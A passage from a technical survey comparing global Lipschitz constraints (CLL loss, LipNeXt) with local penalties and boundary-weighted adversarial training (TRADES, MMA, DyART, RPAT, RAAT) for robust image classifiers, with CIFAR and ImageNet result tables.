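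Cross-entropy does little to widen margins once the loss is small, so they also subtracted a multiple of the certified radius from the loss for correctly classified images. Together with a new activation function, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by 5.81 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.29 points. The constraint on the network did not change, so part of the earlier shortfall came from the loss.

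### Does the constraint make the classifier too smooth?

Liang and Huang argue that a global Lipschitz constraint reduces expressive power. For example, the function 1/x has slopes as steep as 4 on the interval from 0.5 to 1, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it well there. But fitting 1/x is a regression problem, where the output values matter, while a classifier only has to put the boundary in the right place. The 1-Lipschitz score 2/3 − x is enough to decide whether 1/x is greater than 1.5.

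Their experiments test penalties on layer norms rather than networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, because none was meaningfully robust at 4/255. An unpenalized ResNet-18 had 93.2% clean and 37.0% robust accuracy. At its strongest setting, one penalty lowered robust accuracy to 20.0% but left clean accuracy at 93.0%. Clipping the layers' singular values at 1.5, a milder method, raised clean accuracy to 94.2% and robust accuracy to 43.2%. Adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

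These results are good evidence that shrinking layer norms alone is not an adequate defence, but weak evidence that a small global Lipschitz constant greatly reduces accuracy, since clean accuracy usually held steady or rose. None of these penalties rewards a wide margin relative to the constant, so the networks could satisfy them without moving the decision boundary away from the images.

### Does the loss set the trade-off?

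*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) defends global Lipschitz constraints, arguing that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any decision boundary and that the loss's temperature, a number that rescales the logits before the softmax, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The paper is mostly theoretical. It ran each of its toy experiments only once, and it acknowledges that these networks are hard to train.

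The claim about boundaries follows from the scaling argument in the first section, since dividing a score by its Lipschitz constant yields a 1-Lipschitz score with the same boundary. It is harder to establish whether a practical network can represent that score, because every layer has to obey the constraint. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that two families of 1-Lipschitz networks, one of which uses ReLU in residual networks, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They know of no such result for the vector outputs that a classifier with many classes needs.

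The temperature matters because a 1-Lipschitz score can differ only slightly between nearby points of different classes. Suppose the nearest points of two classes are 0.3 apart. A 1-Lipschitz score that is zero midway between them can have a magnitude of at most 0.15 at either point. The logistic function turns a score of 0.15 into a probability of 54%, for a loss of 0.62. The loss is 0.69 on the boundary and 0.77 at a score of 0.15 on the wrong side. Classifying the hardest points correctly therefore reduces the loss very little, and training can reduce it more by widening the margins of easier points, even if this smooths the boundary and mislabels some hard points.

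Dividing the score by a temperature of 0.02 before applying the logistic function changes the loss for a point 0.15 from the boundary to about 0.0006 on the correct side and 7.5 on the wrong side. Errors on hard points then dominate the loss, so training favours accuracy. At very high temperatures, the loss is almost linear in the margin, and training mainly increases the average margin. Depending on the temperature, the same constraint can produce an accurate classifier with small certificates or a less accurate one with larger certificates.

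### The Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss

Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, tie the temperature to the desired margin. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f with a Lipschitz bound K. Their Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL) for one image can be written as

log(1 + exp[(ε − y·f(x)/K) / σ]) + λK²,

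where

σ = 2ε / (h⁻¹(1 − p) − h⁻¹(p)) and h⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Here h is the logistic function and h⁻¹ is its inverse, so the scale simplifies to σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The ratio y·f(x)/K is the image's certified distance from the boundary, with a negative sign if the prediction is wrong. Subtracting it from ε gives the amount by which the image falls short of the desired radius, and σ sets how sharply the loss reacts. Rescaling f leaves the first term unchanged because of the division by K. The small penalty λK² stops K from growing without limit, and on CIFAR-10 any λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ worked about equally well.

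The parameter p sets the slack, which is the tolerance for images inside the margin. Without the ε in the exponent, the logistic function would assign a probability of p at distance ε on the wrong side of the boundary and 1 − p at distance ε on the correct side. A small p makes this transition steep. For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, log 999 is about 6.91, so σ is about 0.0217. For p = 0.25, σ is about 0.137. The first term of the loss then has these values:

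| Certified distance | Loss at p = 0.001 | Loss at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, correct side | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| 0.15, correct side | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0, on the boundary | 6.91 | 1.39 |
| 0.15, wrong side | 13.8 | 2.30 |

On the boundary the loss is always −log p, so halving p raises the price of a boundary point by 0.69.

Losch and colleagues give 1/σ as the Lipschitz constant of the network together with its output function. Here 1/σ is 1/0.0217, or about 46, but this actually bounds the slope of the scaled score that enters the logistic function. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the output probability changes by at most about 11.5 per unit of distance. With p = 0.25, 1/σ is only 7.3. Less slack means a larger constant and a less smooth classifier, although the certificate at each image still depends only on f/K.

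The code may define p differently from the printed formula, so it is worth checking before reusing their settings. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 1/σ = 9.2, but Losch and colleagues report a constant of 10.6, which is the value for p = 0.005. Their other Tiny-ImageNet settings also match the formula only if p is replaced by p/2. Halving p would also explain how they could test p = 0.8, since the printed formula gives a negative σ for p above 0.5.

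Losch and colleagues first compared CLL with GloRo on two moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. The crescents were exactly 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier could certify every point at ε = 0.15. On 2,000 training points, a seven-layer network trained with GloRo learned an overly smooth boundary that left some points inside the margin. The same architecture trained with CLL, with p falling from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² during training, certified every point. When they raised p to 0.25, the CLL boundary resembled GloRo's, and at p = 0.75 it was almost straight in places, so the loss caused the over-smoothing in this experiment.

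They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks with 3, 7 and 25 layers on the crescents, and none certified more than 90% of the points. They attribute this to the low Lipschitz constant. But they varied only the depth and a margin weight, not the temperature, so a badly chosen temperature could explain the result equally well.

A fixed temperature does not help GloRo. When Losch and colleagues multiplied its logits by various constants, the results hardly changed, because training can undo the multiplication by shrinking the weights. GloRo's loss favors larger logits for certified images and smaller ones for uncertified images, so training in effect sets the temperature. A fixed temperature works only if K is also fixed, as in a 1-Lipschitz network, or divided out, as in CLL.

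For photographs, Losch and colleagues replaced the loss of existing methods and adjusted ε and p so that clean accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the original. SOC, CPL and SLL are types of 1-Lipschitz layer. SLL's original loss already includes a margin offset and a temperature. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. CLL results are averages over nine runs.

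| Network | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutional layers | GloRo | 77.4 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 24.8 |
| 4 convolutional layers | CLL | 77.6 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| SOC, 20 layers | Original | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| SOC, 20 layers | CLL | 77.4 | 64.2 | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| CPL, 85 layers | Original | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| CPL, 85 layers | CLL | 78.8 | 65.9 | 51.6 | 38.1 |
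| SLL, 85 layers | Original | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| SLL, 85 layers | CLL | 73.0 | 65.5 | 57.8 | 51.0 |

CLL improved certified accuracy wherever the original loss lacked a temperature. It brought no gain on SLL because, according to Losch and colleagues, the SLL loss already does nearly the same thing on a 1-Lipschitz network. On the four-layer network, the gain came with a larger Lipschitz constant for the network and its output function (11.6 instead of 7.4) and a tighter bound. The steepest change they could find between two inputs was 80% of the product bound with CLL and 71% with GloRo.

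Increasing p from 0.01 to 0.8 on the four-layer network lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy peaked at 61.9% for p = 0.4. Even with the least slack (p = 0.01), clean accuracy was about 14 points below that of the naturally trained network in the previous section. The two networks differ in more than the constraint, but calibrating the loss evidently does not close the gap on photographs by itself.

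The desired radius and the slack also have to be tuned together. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, ε = 0.5 with p = 0.05 gave 37.1% clean accuracy and 25.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. Raising ε to 0.75 and lowering p to 0.005 improved both slightly, to 37.5% and 26.0%.

### Larger networks and generated images

Larger networks and more data have closed much of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled a 1-Lipschitz network to two billion parameters by training orthogonal layers with much less computation. Instead of rebuilding each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, their optimizer multiplies the current matrix by a rotation close to the identity. The exact rotation is a matrix exponential, but each training step is so small that the first few terms of its series are usually enough. Once per epoch, the optimizer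 replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. A layer mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one position up, down, left or right, and values shifted off one edge wrap around to the opposite edge. A shift preserves length exactly because it only rearranges values. Hu and colleagues prove that, with this wrap-around, shifts and their negatives are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length.

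The next table compares the CIFAR-10 results of LipNeXt with those of BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network from 2025. Generated images are extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
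| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the 256-million-parameter network's training data raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. BRONet gained similar amounts with no increase in size, so the extra data seems to matter more than the new architecture. According to Brau and colleagues, one study of CIFAR-10 found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of this size will require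 twice as much data as the last.

ImageNet remains much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet, the oldest network in the comparison, uses power iteration to regulate its Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified, ε = 36/255 | Clean / certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
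| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has about one twenty-third as many parameters. The 8.2-point gain at ε = 1 is over LiResNet, which is about forty times smaller. LipNeXt does keep improving with size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Added depth helped less, and certified accuracy stopped rising between 64 and 128 layers.

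Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training but introduces rounding errors. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of the Lipschitz constant behind its certificates then depends on the numerical precision of the whole pipeline, not just the final certification step.

### The remaining case for local methods

These results weaken one argument for local regularization, that a global constraint must greatly reduce accuracy. The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, only about a point below the naturally trained network in the previous section. The comparison favors LipNeXt because the other network was trained without generated images, but the gap was once more than 15 points. Leino and colleagues' theorem also rules out any advantage in principle for local constants on a fixed set of images, and on GloRo's network a local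 bound certified only about two points more than the global one.

The accuracy loss remains large on ImageNet. Ordinary networks with fewer than 100 million parameters exceed 80% clean accuracy there, while LipNeXt reaches 57% with two billion. A local method that kept most of an ordinary network's accuracy would be useful even without a certificate.

The global results above also cover only small ℓ2 changes. Liang and Huang attacked an early 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Its designers built it for ℓ2 robustness, so this was a harsh test, but a good ℓ2 certificate does not guarantee ℓ∞ robustness.

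A global constraint also restricts the choice of architecture. The standard attention layer in a transformer has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies its input by weights that depend on that same input, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Attention does have a finite constant on a bounded region around an image, so a transformer can keep its standard attention layers under a local penalty.

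## Penalizing the local Lipschitz constant near the decision boundary

A local penalty leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty measures how much the outputs change around each training image, and λ sets its weight. It does not certify robustness, so it is worth using only if it gives better clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training of the same network. Boundary weighting gives more influence to images with small input margins, whereas some penalties treat all training images alike.

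### Penalties around every image

A gradient penalty measures the rate of change at the image itself, usually as the squared norm of the loss gradient, ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖². Backpropagation computes this gradient in one pass, but training must then differentiate it with respect to the weights, so each update takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

Gradient penalties approximate adversarial training at very small ε. The single-step FGSM attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓ loss‖₁, so training against it is nearly the same as penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. At the usual values of ε, the gradient changes within the ε-ball and the approximation breaks down. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, object that a penalty computed only at the training images poorly reflects the region around them, and note that such methods had not achieved strong robustness.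 In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a gradient penalty reached 21% robust accuracy, less than half the figure for TRADES. Finlay and colleagues increased the distance to adversarial examples sixfold, but they combined their penalty with adversarial training, so their result does not show what the penalty achieves alone.

TRADES looks for the worst neighbour within ε instead. Its loss is

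cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. PGD searches for the x′ that maximizes this divergence. It usually takes ten steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so an update needs more than ten times the computation of an ordinary training update. The penalty depends on the total change in the output, not on the change divided by the distance. A short steep stretch near x therefore adds little if the output changes little overall.

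Although β is the same for every image, TRADES already penalizes images near the boundary more heavily. Suppose an attack lowers the gap between two logits by 2. If the gap falls from 6 to 4, the probability of the correct class only drops from 99.8% to 98.2%, and the divergence is 0.011. If the gap falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 73% to 27%, and the divergence is 0.46, about 43 times as large.

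A much cheaper option is to sample a neighbour at random. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* applies this idea to an embedding network φ, which turns an image into a short vector for a simple classifier to label. For each training image x, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get a neighbour x′, and then penalizes

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²).

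The penalty is zero whenever the embedding moves by at most L times the distance between the two images. It requires only one extra forward pass per batch. The experiments used a target of L = 0.032 and a penalty weight of λ = 10.

On CIFAR-10, the trained network still exceeded the target on 95% of the sampled pairs, and its average stretch was 0.081. Raising λ from 1 to 100 lowered this share to 40%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 67%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with only 9,469 training images, the same increase in λ lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 31%.

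Random neighbours are also a poor way to measure φ's slope in the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose φ is nearly linear, takes 3,072 pixel values and is steep in only one direction, with slope s. Random noise lies mostly in the other directions, so the typical measured stretch is s/√3072, or about s/55. A network could meet the target of 0.032 on typical samples and still have a slope of 1.8 in the steep direction. As with rescaled logits, the network can lower the penalty by shrinking the embedding, without becoming more robust.

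The robustness results vary accordingly. On MNIST, a nearest-prototype classifier on the penalized embedding kept 53% accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.20, while every model without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 change needed to alter a nearest-prototype classifier's prediction was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. This was measured with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, the paper's results section describes a clear gain at small ε, but its discussion describes none. The experiments did not include AutoAttack.

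### Natural error and boundary error

TRADES is based on a split of the robust error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under some change within ε:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In TRADES, the cross-entropy term targets natural error, the divergence term targets boundary error, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

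Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy estimates the boundary error. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked it with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training had a natural error of 14.4% and a boundary error of 32.5%, while TRADES had 17.1% and 28.6%. Compared with adversarial training, TRADES lowered boundary error by 3.8 points and raised natural error by 2.7 points.

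This split is the main argument for boundary weighting. At ε = 0.03, an image whose input margin increases from 0.02 to 0.04 no longer counts toward the boundary error. An increase from 0.10 to 0.12 changes neither error, so it isn't worth losing any accuracy to achieve.

### MMA training

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, tries to enlarge the input margins directly. Let d(x) be the input margin of a correctly classified image. The objective to minimize is

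sum of max(0, d_max − d(x)) over correctly classified images + β × sum of loss(x, y) over misclassified images.

An image stops contributing once its margin reaches d_max. Below that threshold, every image has the same weight.

Ordinary backpropagation cannot differentiate the margin d(x), because d(x) is found by searching for the nearest boundary point. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at this point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. The correct class and the highest-scoring other class have equal scores there. An update that lowers the loss puts the correct class ahead, so the point is no longer on the boundary and the nearest boundary point is now farther from the image.

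To find the boundary point, MMA runs PGD with an initial perturbation size and then does a binary search along the line from the image through the result. The search moves outward if the network still labels the PGD result correctly, and back towards the image otherwise. This adds some forward passes to the usual PGD steps. The search only finds a boundary point along this line, and a closer one may exist in another direction.

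For correctly classified images with margins below d_max, the network then trains with cross-entropy at the boundary point. For misclassified images, it trains with cross-entropy on the unmodified image. Adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. If an image has a margin of 0.01, adversarial training at ε = 0.03 can use a point well past the boundary, while MMA uses a point on it. Ding and colleagues show that adversarial training raises an upper bound on the margin when ε is larger than the margin, and a lower bound when ε is smaller.

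### Weighting by an estimate of the margin

Finding the decision boundary for every image takes a lot of computation, so several methods estimate how close each image is to it and weight the training loss accordingly. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) counts the PGD steps needed to change an image's predicted label and gives more weight to images that need fewer steps. Adversarial training already runs PGD, so counting the steps adds almost no computation.

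The PGD step count is coarse, though. With steps of 2/255, images with margins of 0.001 and 0.007 can both change label at the first step. An indirect PGD path can also make a nearby boundary appear far away. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that the count is often an inaccurate measure of an image's robustness.

MAIL, another reweighting method, instead uses margins between the network's outputs, which can be large even when the image is close to the boundary. MART multiplies the TRADES divergence by one minus the probability of the correct class, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies or labels with low confidence. MART has the same weakness as MAIL because it also infers closeness to the boundary from the outputs.

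### DyART and the speed of the boundary

An update that moves the boundary away from one image may bring it closer to another. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which the image's input margin grows during training. They derive the formula

speed = (rate at which the update raises the logit margin at x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖,

where x̂ is the nearest boundary point and φ is the logit margin. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the norm in the denominator is the ℓ1 norm.

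The denominator is the slope of the logit margin at the boundary, which is why the local Lipschitz constant matters there. The same increase in the logit margin yields more robustness when the slope is smaller. For example, if an update raises the margin at x̂ by 0.1, the boundary moves by about 0.01 when the slope is 10 and by about 0.001 when the slope is 100.

Xu and colleagues measured these speeds for a single update of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in two partly trained networks, one with 0% robust accuracy and the other with 42%. They looked at images from the batch used for the update that were correctly classified with margins below 8/255. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of these images in the first network and 29.4% in the second.

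Their remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a cost that depends on the input margin R to the cross-entropy on unmodified images. The cost is

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

Its slope has magnitude exp(−αR), so smaller margins have greater weight. An update can still move the boundary closer to an image with a small margin, but it must then gain more margin on other images to lower the total cost. The gradient of the cost also includes the division by ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖ from the speed formula. MMA treats this factor as a constant, so it does not follow the true gradient of the margin, as Xu and colleagues point out.

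The exact nearest boundary point is expensive to find because the search has to consider every rival class separately. DyART therefore replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth maximum,

(1/b) · log of the sum of exp(b · z_j) over all rival classes j,

where z_j is the logit of class j. The smooth maximum is never below the true one, so the resulting "soft" boundary lies between the image and the true boundary, and the soft margin never overstates the true margin. With ten classes and the setting b = 5, the logit margin on the soft boundary is at most log(9)/5, or 0.44. The search takes 20 iterations, and each needs about as much computation as a PGD step, so DyART's search takes about twice as long as that of ordinary ten-step adversarial training. Training begins with ten epochs on unmodified images because the margin cost applies only to images on the correct side of the soft boundary.

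On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, or about 0.063, so the weight falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 just below the cutoff at r₀. The exponential therefore weights vulnerable images similarly, and most of the boundary weighting comes from the cutoff.

DyART reduced the conflict between images but did not eliminate it. In a single update of the network with no robust accuracy, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images with margins below 4/255, compared with 29.2% under adversarial training.

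### An example with two images

Suppose each image is a single number and the boundary is at 0.40. Image A, at 0.39, belongs to the class on the left, and image B, at 0.50, belongs to the class on the right. Their input margins are 0.01 and 0.10. At ε = 0.03, an attacker can change the predicted label of A but not of B. Moving the boundary right increases A's margin and reduces B's by the same amount.

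If training maximizes the average margin with equal weights, the two images' effects on the boundary cancel, and it does not move. DyART gives A a weight of exp(−0.03) ≈ 0.97 and B a weight of zero, because B's margin is above r₀.

Adversarial training falls in between. Suppose the score for the correct class changes by 10 per unit of distance. The attack lowers A's score to −0.2 and B's to 0.7. The logistic loss gradient then has magnitude 0.55 for A and 0.33 for B, so B pulls 60% as hard as A. The table shows the margins after one update, with each update scaled so that A's pull alone would move the boundary by 0.03.

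| Objective | B's pull relative to A's | New margin of A | New margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, equal weights | 100% | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| DyART's margin cost | 0% | 0.040 | 0.070 |

Only DyART's update puts both images out of the attacker's reach. B loses some margin, but it had more than it needed. Further updates would move the boundary quickly until B's margin reached 0.063, by which point A's weight would have fallen to 0.87. B would then have weight too, so the net pull would drop from 0.87 to about 0.04 and the boundary would move slowly towards the midpoint. With MMA's objective and d_max set to the same threshold, the boundary would stop when B's margin fell to 0.063, because MMA gives both images equal weight below the threshold.

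Adversarial training would also protect both images after a few more updates, and how quickly depends on the steepness of the scores. With a slope of 100 instead of 10, B's pull would be only 0.1% of A's. Cross-entropy therefore provides some boundary weighting by itself, but flattening the scores weakens this effect. Boundary weighting cannot resolve a conflict between two images that are equally close to the boundary. If both margins were 0.01, the pulls would cancel under all three objectives.

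### Results against AutoAttack

The next table shows Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, in percent. All methods used the same wide residual network, with settings chosen for the best robust accuracy at 8/255. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Method | Clean | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 16/255 | Boundary error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 79.08 | 53.20 | 16.12 | 32.45 |
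| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 54.28 | 21.59 | 28.64 |
| MART | 83.37 | 76.58 | 52.91 | 18.80 | 30.46 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 44.02 | 13.78 | 39.20 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 76.72 | 38.16 | 7.55 | 48.43 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96 | 77.65 | 50.14 | 16.98 | 33.82 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 54.69 | 20.79 | 30.86 |

GAIRAT's weights have the opposite of their intended effect. GAIRAT has the lowest natural error of all the methods but by far the highest boundary error, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 15 points below that of plain adversarial training. Adding MAIL's weights to TRADES raised clean accuracy by one point and lowered robust accuracy by four.

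MMA's reported advantage also disappeared under AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues found that MMA matched the best adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but here its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 9 points lower than that of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is also lower.

DyART is the only boundary-weighted method in the table that clearly improves on adversarial training. It gains 1.5 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 and loses 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Its main advantage over TRADES is 2.6 points of clean accuracy. The two differ by only 0.4 points in robust accuracy at 8/255, and TRADES is 0.8 points better at 16/255.

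On Tiny-ImageNet, an 18-layer residual network trained with DyART reached 49.7% clean and 18.0% robust accuracy, compared with 48.1% and 16.5% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with additional generated images, DyART reached 93.7% and 63.9%, but much of that increase may come from the extra data, as it did for the 1-Lipschitz networks in the previous section.

### The dispute over boundary images

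These methods differ in how they treat images near the boundary. GAIRAT and MAIL give them more weight. MMA perturbs them less during training, because it moves an image no farther than the boundary. Temporal ensembling (TE) changes their targets, because a fully confident label may be wrong for a heavily perturbed image near another class, and a network can fit such a label only by memorizing it. Two papers with the same first author question whether these images need more robustness training.

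Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarially trained networks already learn these images too well. They measured the mean squared change in the logits when test images were perturbed. In an ordinary network under random noise, the logits changed more for images whose predicted labels flipped, but in an adversarially trained network under PGD, they changed less for images on which the defence failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the network's outputs for these images are already stable, but the images lie too close to the boundary.

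The measurement is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove that training was excessive. An attack succeeds when it lowers the logit margin below zero, so a small change in the logits can be enough when the margin is small. The network may be unsure about these images and give them small logits with gentle slopes, in which case we would expect small logit changes.

Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), asks the logits to change steadily on the way from an image x to its adversarial version x′. In the default version, x̃ is the midpoint between the two, z denotes the logits, and the penalty is proportional to

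‖2z(x̃) − z(x) − z(x′)‖².

This penalty is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the ends. If the logit margin falls from 2 to −1, a midpoint value of 0.5 gives no penalty, however close the two ends are. RPAT therefore limits how much the logits bend, not how steeply they change, unlike the penalties at the start of this section. Wang and Liu's theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant by the largest slope at the unperturbed images plus a small term, but it doesn't limit that slope, which can still be large. The penalty is closer to the methods in the next section, which make the loss linear.

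RPAT is also a weak test of the theory behind it. The penalty applies to all images, including those the network already defends successfully, so any improvement could come from smoother outputs in general. Beyond ordinary adversarial training, RPAT needs only the logits at the original image and at the midpoint, so it adds little computation compared with the PGD search.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the role of boundary images more directly. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and counted a correctly classified image as a boundary image if an attack of radius 0.8/255, a tenth of ε, could change its predicted label. When they reduced the training perturbations for these images to 0.8/255 or zero, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for the other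 images lowered robust accuracy considerably.

Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the weights or perturbations of boundary images does little for robustness, but their narrow definition of a boundary image limits this conclusion. In the example above, with ε = 0.03, a boundary image would need a margin below 0.003, so even image A would not qualify. DyART gives extra weight to all images with margins up to twice ε, most of which Wang and colleagues would not count as boundary images. The experiment also compares groups of different sizes. If few images lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary, changing how the network trains on them would have a small effect simply because there are few of them. A fairer comparison would make the same change to an equally large random group.

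Images this close to the boundary may also be poor candidates for robustness. An image with a margin of 0.5/255 needs a margin 16 times larger to withstand attacks at 8/255, and enlarging it that much may require moving the boundary closer to many other images. The experiment is thus compatible with a middle position, in which training focuses on images that an attacker can reach but does not require a margin of the full ε for those closest to the boundary.

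Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) follows this pattern, using perturbations of up to ε/10 for boundary images and up to ε for the rest. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example with different crops, and adds a consistency penalty. The penalty pushes the network's prediction for a mixture of the two adversarial copies toward the same mixture of its predictions for the two clean copies. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, each of these changes improved both clean and robust accuracy.

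### What the newer methods gain

Both papers tested an 18-layer residual network and report the same baseline results, so their figures can be combined in one table. It shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured against AutoAttack at 8/255. Consistency-AT adds a penalty to adversarial training when the adversarial versions of two altered copies of an image produce different predictions.

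| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 |
| Adversarial training + RPAT | 83.20 | 48.00 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 |
| TRADES + RPAT | 80.02 | 47.47 |
| MART | 77.93 | 46.70 |
| MART + RPAT | 75.44 | 47.03 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 |
| Consistency-AT + RPAT | 84.12 | 48.98 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 |

Adding RPAT to adversarial training or Consistency-AT raised robust accuracy by about 1.3 points and improved clean accuracy. The gain did not extend to TRADES, whose robust accuracy fell slightly, or to MART, which lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. TRADES already penalizes output changes between x and x′, which may leave less for RPAT to improve.

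RAAT is better than adversarial training in both columns, but its lead over Consistency-AT is only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, about the size of the variation between runs. Consistency-AT with RPAT beats the newer RAAT on both measures. RAAT's advantage also looks larger under weaker attacks, with a lead over adversarial training of 2.7 points against ten-step PGD and 1.2 points against AutoAttack.

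MART shows the same effect more strongly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it scored 1.8 points higher than adversarial training against ten-step PGD and 2.5 points higher against hundred-step PGD, but the two methods did equally well against AutoAttack. Adding PGD steps therefore did not reveal the problem.

The trade-offs are easier to see on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The results below all use the same type of network, but only those for adversarial training, RPAT and RAAT come from experiments run for the two papers. Wang and colleagues copied the others from earlier publications, which often used additional training techniques.

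| Method | Treatment of boundary images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Same as other images | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 58.43 | 17.54 |
| MAIL | More weight | 60.74 | 22.44 |
| MMA | Perturbation only up to the boundary | 60.60 | 18.40 |
| TE | Softer targets | 56.45 | 26.30 |
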